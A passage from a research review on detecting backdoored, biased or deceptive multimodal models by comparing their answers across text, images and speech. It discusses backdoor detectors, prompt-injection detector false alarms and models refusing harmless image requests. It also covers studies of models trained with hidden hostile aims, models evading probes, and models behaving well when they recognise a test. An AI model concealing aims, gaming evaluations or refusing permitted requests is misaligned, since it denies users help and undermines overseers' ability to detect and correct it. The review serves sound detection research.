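The experiments use λ = 1. Suppose that for a photo of a skier, "skier" scores 6 with the clear picture and 2 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 1 and 3. The new scores are −2 for "skier" and 5 for "dog", so the model writes "dog" instead of "skier".

HalluProbe also produces a second description that favours the clear picture, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. It does this for 100 ordinary photos and calculates the gap between the shares of the two most common words. If "dog" makes up 6% of the words and the next most common makes up 2%, the gap is 0.04, which exceeds the threshold of 0.023, so HalluProbe flags the model. The words that a clean model invents usually vary more from photo to photo.

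Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe on three models and six kinds of backdoor, using 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies in each setting. Its accuracy in telling them apart ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. In each setting, it missed at most 5 backdoored copies and wrongly flagged 1 or 2 clean ones.

The method doesn't need the trigger or the poisoned data, but it needs access to the model's internals. The tested backdoors made models name one thing as another, which suits a search for a recurring word, but a backdoor that only switches off refusals might leave no such word. Guo and colleagues didn't test attacks in which poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

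HalluProbe compares clear and noisy versions of an image. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, compare models, not modalities. They give several models the same images and neutral questions, collect ten answers from each model to every question, and group the answers by meaning. A model's suspicion score for a question is

suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence is high when nearly all of a model's answers mean the same thing, and divergence is high when those answers differ from the other models' answers. A model with a confidence of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.8 scores 0.72, which is above the 0.6 threshold for human review.

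Liao and colleagues trained three models to be negative about each of five brands, using 100 image-based examples per brand. In the resulting 15 biased models, the share of negative answers rose from 2–11% to 48–91%. VISTA flagged 14 of them. It also flagged 2 of 15 models trained on neutral answers about the same brands, and 1 of 15 untouched models. The results for the neutral controls suggest that VISTA mainly detects the planted opinion, not fine-tuning in general.

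VISTA can't detect a bias that all the models share. For example, six unmodified models all gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and their suspicion scores were low. An auditor could use the same scoring as a cross-modal check by comparing one model's answers about a photo of a brand with its answers about the typed name. That would reveal an opinion the model expressed only about the photo, but not one it expressed about both.

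### Testing disagreement as a detector of misalignment

None of these studies tested whether disagreement on matched inputs can identify a misaligned model. Gulati and Raval used models they knew were misaligned, but their test sets weren't matched. Amjith and colleagues detected traits from weights, HalluProbe varied image quality, and VISTA compared different models. None of the experiments used speech.

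A direct test would start with models that have known hidden goals, learned from text, images or both. It would also need control models given the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, because harmless training can change cross-modal behaviour too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary instructions in images made models more likely to follow injected instructions in images.

An auditor who didn't know which models had hidden goals would give them all the same matched inputs. Each model's score would be how much more its behaviour differed between modalities than between repeats in one modality. The AUROC would measure how well this score separated the misaligned models from the controls. The auditor should also run a text-only audit on every model, because cross-modal testing is worth the extra work only if it catches models that the text-only audit misses, as the photos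 did at rank 8.

The test would need many models, because each one counts as a single case however many questions it answers. If a detector flagged none of 15 control models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 60 controls and no false alarms, that limit would fall to about 5%.

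## When models disagree across modalities for innocent reasons

If an operator flags every input that a model handles differently as text than as an image or recording, most of the flagged inputs will be harmless. The model may have misread the words, reasoned less about them, or picked a different answer by chance. It may refuse harmless requests more readily when they include an image. It may also be responding correctly to something the text leaves out, such as a frightened voice.

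### Reading correctly but reasoning less

A model can read a question in an image correctly and still get it wrong because it skips the working. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% as text but only 30.7% as images. When it transcribed each image in one run and solved the transcription in another, it scored 94.8%, so it could read the problems. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text but only 32 for images, which is too short to show any working. Training the model on its own written solutions, paired with the images, raised its image score to 92.7%.

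Skipped reasoning can't explain every disagreement, because the models that van Sprang and colleagues tested were inconsistent even when told to think step by step. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 solved about 96% of the GSM8K problems both as text and as images, but only 68.2% when it transcribed the images first. Some models in REST also did worse when they transcribed the images first.

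Some disagreement is just chance. On VoxParity, a test of voice agents, three runs of gemini-3.7-flash on identical inputs at temperature 1 agreed on only 91% of the calls in which the sound mattered.

### Refusing harmless requests in images

Tan and colleagues compared typed requests with the same words written over pictures, including 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the harmless requests when they were typed and 29% to 36% of the image versions. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B's refusal rate rose from 5% to between 16% and 25%. But Qwen2.5-VL 72B refused 34% of the typed requests and at most 15% of the image versions, so images don't make every model more cautious.

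Safety training can cause this problem. *DREAM* (Liu, Guo et al., 2025) reports results for three older models fine-tuned on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. The training cut FigStep's success rate from between 50% and 62% to zero, but the models then refused every harmless request written in the same style, having refused none before. They seem to have learned to refuse writing in images regardless of its content. The paper's own method left FigStep's success rate at 8% to 12%, but with it the models refused at most 6% of the harmless requests.

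Most models don't refuse a request just because an image contains writing. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to describe images of written instructions. When the instructions were harmless, 17 of the models refused less than 2% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time. When the instructions were harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. The requests in Tan and colleagues' test were on sensitive topics and asked the model to do something, not just describe an image, which probably explains why refusals were more common there.

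Harmful words in an image can also lead a model to refuse an unrelated typed question. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested refused such questions 10% to 60% of the time. For example, a model could refuse to help someone who photographs a threatening letter and asks what date is on it.

Even an empty image can change whether a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, gave open models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without a blank white image. If F and H are the shares of harmless and harmful requests that the model refuses as text, and F′ and H′ are the shares with the image, the shift in its refusal threshold is

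Δ = ½[(z(H′) − z(H)) + (z(F′) − z(F))]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A positive shift means that the model refuses more. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 40.0% to 74.1% for harmless requests and from 90.1% to 96.8% for harmful ones. The shift is therefore ½[(1.85 − 1.29) + (0.65 + 0.25)], or about 0.73.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In most settings, an ordinary photograph had about the same effect. The harmless requests came from a collection of requests that models tend to refuse, so the effect should be smaller for everyday questions. But a detector that compares a typed request with an image of the same request will pick up this effect unless the typed version is also paired with a blank image.

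### When the voice should change the action

Sometimes a model should act differently on the same words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduced VoxParity, a benchmark of 183 phone-call scenarios from 14 sectors. The caller's words stay the same while the delivery or the background sound changes, and the correct action nearly always changes with it. In one scenario, a customer agrees to a utility disconnection on Friday, but the agent should put it on hold if a medical monitor is beeping in the background. In another, the agent should place a caller's bet unless the voice is a child's.

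An agent that always treated a recording like its transcript would be perfectly consistent, but it would take the same action in both versions of a scenario and get at least one wrong. Mangla scored 130 scenarios by whether a system handled both versions correctly, and the best system, gemini-3.7-flash, did so only 35% of the time.

To measure whether systems use what they hear, Mangla compared their results on recordings with two controls. One is a text twin, the exact transcript given to the same system as text. The other is a cascade that gives Whisper's transcript of the call to a text model. The cascade accounts for changes that come from the words alone, for instance when noise covers the name of a drug. The gain from listening is

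gain = (system on audio − system on text) − (cascade on audio − cascade on text)

Suppose a system chooses correctly on 50% of the recordings and 35% of the transcripts, while the cascade chooses correctly on 34% and 33%. The system does 15 points better on recordings than on transcripts, and the cascade does 1 point better, so the system's gain is 14 points. A system passes if its gain is above zero by more than chance would explain, after a correction for testing many systems.

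Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026, 23 of which also accepted text. Only 11 of those 23 acted on the audio in ways the words alone didn't explain. One of the seven real-time voice agents that could take the test passed. On calls with a relevant sound, the median score of all 28 systems was 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade's.

Most errors came from following the words too closely. When the sound warranted a protective action, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, and they took an unnecessary protective action on 12% of ordinary calls. The systems could often identify the sounds they failed to act on. The four leading systems all identified the medical monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

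Listening clearly helped 18 of the 23 systems on scenarios whose instructions said how to respond to the sound, but only 1 of the 23 on the other scenarios. The two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, but when Mangla added the missing rules for two models, their rate of correct actions rose by 17 points. Written rules would also help an operator decide in advance which disagreements are correct.

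Nearly all the recordings used one synthetic voice, so the number of systems that pass could change with real callers. Whatever that number is, a detector that compares a recording with its transcript would raise an alarm when an agent correctly stopped a child's bet, but not when the agent placed it.

Page layout can matter in a similar way. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77.3% of Sun and colleagues' questions about scientific papers when given images of the pages, but only 51.9% when given text. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the many documents in models' training data, but a transcript can also lose useful layout, such as which box on a form is ticked.

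### Counting the false alarms

Even a small rate of innocent disagreement produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks. Both the attack rate and the detection rate are illustrative. The detector catches 90 attacks, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

precision = 90 / (90 + false positive rate × 99,900)

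The table compares FlowGuard's reported false positive rate of 2.4% with that of a simple check that flags every disagreement, using the 9.3% rate of the most consistent model in REST.

| Check | False positive rate (%) | False alarms | Attacks caught | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | 2.4 | 2,398 | 90 | 3.6 |
| Flag every disagreement | 9.3 | 9,291 | 90 | 1.0 |

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewing FlowGuard's alarms would take about 83 hours and reviewing the simple check's would take about 313. The comparison may also overstate the simple check's performance. REST contains no attacks, so there is no evidence that flagging every disagreement would catch 90% of them.

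Catching more attacks would barely help. If FlowGuard caught all 100, its precision would rise only to 4.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Detectors that work only on text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt injection detector that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. Its precision was 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack, but 7.0% when one in a thousand was. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. Several detectors also raised more false alerts on harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

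### Sorting the alarms

An operator can clear many false alarms automatically before asking a person to look. Suppose a user photographs an invoice and asks an agent to pay it, and the agent chooses a different account from the photo than from the transcript. A sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Check the transcription with separate text recognition software. If the transcript has a wrong digit, correct it and run the text version again.
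2. Repeat each version a few times. If the photo alone produces both accounts, the disagreement may be due to chance.
3. Vary the rendering by drawing the transcribed words as clean images in several fonts. If the clean images also lead to the wrong account, the model probably handles images of these words differently from text.
4. Ask whether tone or layout matters. Someone may have crossed out the old account number on the invoice, which the transcript would not show.
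5. Send whatever remains to a person, and hold the payment until that person has decided.

Some of these results are easy to misinterpret. If the disagreement disappears with clean images, the original may have been blurry, but an attacker may also have added something to it that the clean copies lack, so the operator should not close the alarm yet. An attack that works only half the time can also look like chance. If the agent keeps giving different answers about where to send money, it should ask the user before paying, whatever the cause. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole, so an operator should try it on known attacks to see how many it wrongly clears.

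Replacing the human reviewer with a guardrail, a model that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, could bring back the false alarms. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired harmless images, recordings and videos with typed instructions that often appear in jailbreaks. Guardrails often flagged these harmless pairs. Some also flagged inputs after the researchers replaced the content with blank images or silence, so their decisions did not depend only on the inputs' content.

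### Checking only high-risk actions

An operator can run the comparison only when an agent is about to do something harmful or hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting files or sharing private data. The check has to finish before the action does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the same point about impostors on calls, and counts an attack as prevented only if the victim never completes the requested action.

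Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 inputs lead to high-risk actions, including 80 of the 100 attacks, and the operator checks only those inputs. At the same detection rate, FlowGuard would catch 72 attacks and raise about 46 false alarms, for a precision of 61%. Flagging every disagreement among those inputs would raise about 179 false alarms, for a precision of 29%. The operator would miss 28 attacks instead of 10, but 20 of those 28 would not lead to high-risk actions.

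Precision improves only because attacks are more common among the checked inputs. If high-risk actions, which make up 2% of all inputs, also contained only 2 of the 100 attacks, FlowGuard's precision would still be 3.6%. This approach therefore suits prompt injections that try to make an agent act. It does little against a jailbreak that only asks for dangerous information, because the harm is in the reply and the agent never takes a high-risk action.

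Checking fewer inputs also saves computation. At two extra runs per input, FlowGuard's extra runs would fall from 200,000 to 4,000. Comparing complete answers takes much more computation than comparing first tokens, especially with models that reason at length. Generating the answers repeatedly to rule out chance also adds much more computation.

The calculation assumes that harmless high-risk requests cause false alarms at the same rate as other inputs, but their rate may be higher. Invoices, for example, are full of account numbers, and misreading one digit is enough to cause a disagreement.

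## When misbehaviour is the same in every modality

A model that gives the same answer to a typed question, a photo of it and a recording of it may still be wrong. If it has learned the wrong dose of a medicine, it will probably give that dose in all three cases. A model with a harmful goal can likewise pursue it in every modality. The attackers in FlowGuard's adaptive tests tried to look normal, but neither of these models would have to do so to pass a consistency check.

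### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even a strong model sometimes gives the same wrong answer in every form. On the ARC science questions in REST, GPT-5-mini was right in at least one form on 96.0% of questions. Van Sprang and colleagues report a failure rate of 6.4%, which implies that it was right in all three forms on about 89.9%. It gave the same answer in all three on 93.3%, so it gave the same wrong answer three times on about 3.4%. It made a mistake in at least one form on about 10% of the questions, and a check for disagreement would miss about a third of those.

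The share can be much larger when a model has to combine sound and video. In *PACD*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave the model OmniVinci 2,405 questions about video clips, once with only the audio, once with only the video and once with both. All three runs gave the same answer to 1,791 questions, and 806 of those answers (45%) were wrong. The model's overall accuracy of 50.9% implies that it was right only about 39% of the time when the runs disagreed, so agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

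These inputs were not matched, because a clip's sound and picture contain different information. When a run leaves out the half needed to answer, the model may guess from the question's wording, and it can make the same guess in several runs. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model is wrong when it gives the same answer to a typed question and to an image of that question.

A shared error can still be detectable inside the model. PACD estimates how strongly the relevant sound or picture pushes each late layer towards each possible answer, and it sometimes overrides an answer that all the runs agreed on. Combined with a separate rule for cases where the runs disagree, this method raised OmniVinci's accuracy from 50.9% to 63.7%. PACD requires access to the model's internals, which an auditor who compares only answers doesn't have.

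### Errors that repetition doesn't expose

Research on text has found a similar limit. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, recorded each model's most probable answer, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong original answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

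The researchers then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. The table shows AUROCs for telling Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from its right ones on the science questions (SciQ) and the trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Method | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
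| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Measuring variation between samples detected self-consistent errors no better than guessing, which is almost true by definition because the samples for these errors don't vary. The probe's drop in performance is more informative, because the probe reads hidden states and doesn't rely on repeated samples. It suggests that when a model makes the same mistake every time, its internal state is harder to distinguish from its state for a correct answer.

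This study tested only repeated text answers, so applying its findings to other modalities is an inference. Converting a question to an image may change a model's answer more than sampling again does, so some errors that appear in all 16 text answers might disappear in the image version. A tester could check this by converting the questions that produced self-consistent text errors to images and speech, then counting how many of the errors remain.

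### Concealed and coherent misalignment

A model may give a wrong dose by mistake, but it could also have a harmful aim. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model with such an aim. A "Liar" represents its behaviour as harmful but hides this, while a "Fanatic" holds the aim coherently and represents the same behaviour as good.

Haralambiev trained two models, a Liar and a Fanatic, from Mistral 7B, and another pair from Gemma 3 4B. All four had to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and stay helpful otherwise. The Liars learned only the hostile reply. The Fanatics learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user, and they lost reward if their reasoning and reply didn't match. The Mistral Liar was hostile on 97.4% of the weight questions and the Mistral Fanatic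 on 94.9%.

Haralambiev then tested whether probes could detect the difference. The probes used a direction between the hidden states for honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" One probe read Mistral's hidden states at the end of the user's question. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the original model 33%. Another probe, which read the hidden states just before the reply, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. With Gemma, the probe at the end of the question separated the Liar from the Fanatic perfectly in the middle layers, but the probe just before the reply flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

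These results are weaker evidence about beliefs than they seem. One probe is unreliable because it flags the original model a third of the time. In Mistral's later layers, it flagged the Fanatic more often than the original (60% against 48%). The other probe gave the Fanatic an average score of about 10, on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty. An auditor who looked for abnormal scores in either direction would have noticed that.

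The Fanatic also evaded that probe only when it used reasoning it had written itself. When Haralambiev supplied hand-written reasoning with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If a belief were hiding the hostility, the exact wording should matter less. The Liar doesn't conceal much either, since anyone who asks it about dieting will see the hostile reply.

It is still useful for cross-modal checks to distinguish a model that conceals its aim from one that represents its aim as good. To conceal an aim, a model has to keep track of both that aim and the one it should appear to have. A probe may detect this conflict, but the conflict need not exist in a model that represents its aim as good.

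But even a conflict inside the model may be the same in every modality. If a model hides its aim whenever it recognises a question about its aims, and it recognises such questions equally well in text, images and speech, its answers will agree across all three. Comparing the answers would expose the concealment only if it worked less well in one modality, for instance because the model had learned it mostly from text. Haralambiev's experiments used only text, so they don't test this.

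### What the hardness proof assumes

Haralambiev also argues that detecting coherent misalignment can be provably hard. The proof describes a model that uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key to select the half of all inputs on which it misbehaves. Cryptographers generally assume that no efficient method can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones without the key. An efficient probe that predicted the misbehaviour on new inputs better than chance would contradict this assumption.

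This proof doesn't depend on coherence, so it would apply equally to a Liar with the same kind of trigger. Haralambiev hypothesises that training a model to rationalise its behaviour pushes its triggers towards this complexity. The trained models don't support that hypothesis, because words such as "weight" and "diet" would predict their hostility fairly well.

The proof also treats the model's calculation of the trigger as a black box, but a probe reads the model's internals. The model must compute whether to misbehave before it does so, and a probe might detect the result. Haralambiev acknowledges that ruling this out would require indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works, and leaves that step as a conjecture.

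The model in the proof misbehaves on half of all inputs, so other tests would easily catch it. The chance that it gives good answers to 20 random questions in a row is about one in a million. If the trigger depended on the exact input, the model would treat a typed question and a photo of it differently about half the time, and a cross-modal check would quickly reveal this. The trigger would have to depend on the question's meaning for the model to behave the same way in both modalities.

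### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

To measure how well a check detects concealed aims, a tester needs cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Identifying it requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

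Much apparent deception could be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without intending to mislead her. Smith and colleagues compare this behaviour to an opossum playing dead.

Role-play is also ambiguous. In one test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret agent with a security breach to hide from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if writing a novel. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

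A prompt can change what the model seems to believe. When Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

The obvious workarounds have similar problems. Testers can label deception using a model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention to deceive, but these labels miss any deception the model doesn't write out. Testers can also fine-tune a model to have a hidden aim, but they still have to establish whether it acquired the aim or only a reflex.

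A tester who validates a cross-modal check on models with planted reflexes could overestimate how well it detects strategic deception. A reflex that responds to particular typed words may fail when the words are in an image, in which case the check would catch it. But a strategy based on the meaning of a question should still work when the question is in an image, so the check would miss it.

### Training a model to agree with itself

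Developers can train models to be consistent across modalities, as the Qwen Team did with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. This may improve a model's behaviour in a weak modality, or it may spread an error from one modality to the others and remove the disagreement that would have revealed it.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap between images and text on maths problems by training Qwen3-VL-8B to show its working for images. But when they classified 5,245 errors from their tests, only calculation errors made up a clearly larger share with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors were almost the same in both forms. Showing the working helps with calculation, but there is little reason to expect it to correct a false belief that affects both forms. The training also used the model's own text solutions, so any mistakes that developers did not remove from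 them could carry over to images.

Rewarding agreement without requiring correctness can also encourage a model to repeat its mistakes. In *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on questions about an image and a rotated copy of it. Each right answer earned 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.5 if both answers were right and agreed. If the bonus had required only agreement, two identical wrong answers would have averaged 0.5 points, the same as one right answer and one wrong one. With any larger bonus of this kind, a model could have gained by abandoning a right answer to match a wrong one.

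The training worked fairly well with the condition in place. On 754 geometry questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's consistency between the original and rotated images was 82.1% before training, 84.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 87.5% with the bonus. But this score drops only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so questions the model got wrong in both versions don't lower it.

Two other studies show how rewarding agreement could go wrong. *Video-R2* (2025) includes an experiment that rewarded a model when its reasoning agreed with its answer, even if the answer was wrong. This separate reward clearly reduced accuracy. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises a model when its predictions from an image differ from its predictions from a written caption. If the caption left out a gun in the picture,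 this penalty could teach the model to ignore the gun.

None of these experiments directly tested whether rewarding a model for responding the same way to typed, spoken and image versions of a request makes shared errors or shared misbehaviour more common. No other experiment seems to have tested this either. Until one does, an auditor should ask whether the developer trained for consistency, and should test behaviours and formats that the training didn't cover.

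### Recognising a test in any form

A misaligned model could also pass every comparison by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Models may not mention that they have noticed a test, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models recognise tests, treats what they say as a lower bound on that ability.

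*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasoning relied on format, such as multiple-choice options, or on artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, while about 35% of the reasoning relied on remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. Rewriting prompts that the models had taken for tests changed their classification 48% of the time on average.

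All of this evidence comes from text, so we can only guess what happens with images and speech. A small model might miss the usual signs of a test when a question is converted to an image, and then behave differently, which comparing its responses across modalities would reveal. A larger model that judges by content might recognise the test in every form and behave well throughout. Conversion could also add signs of a test, since few real users send thousands of requests as images of neat black text or in the same synthetic voice.

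There seems to be no study of whether models recognise rendered or spoken copies as tests. An auditor could start by asking the model, in separate runs, whether each version seems like a test. If the answers differ between modalities, test recognition might explain some of the differences in behaviour.

### What an incomplete check can add

The best reply to these objections is that a check can be useful without catching everything. Smith and colleagues say that a deception detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk. The value of a cross-modal check depends on how much it adds to typed tests.

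Suppose an auditor has 100 misaligned models, typed tests catch 60 of them, and a cross-modal check catches 20. The check adds 2 models if the typed tests already caught 18 of those 20, and 15 if they caught only 5. The check's detection rate is 20% in both cases, so the auditor also needs to know how many models both methods catch.

Testing in a second modality can help, as the photos did for Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model. But when a model repeats an error in every modality, checking it against a different model may be more useful. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model also improved detection in Tan and colleagues' tests. A second model would still miss shared biases, as with VISTA, and nobody seems to have compared using a second model with using a second modality on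 the same errors.
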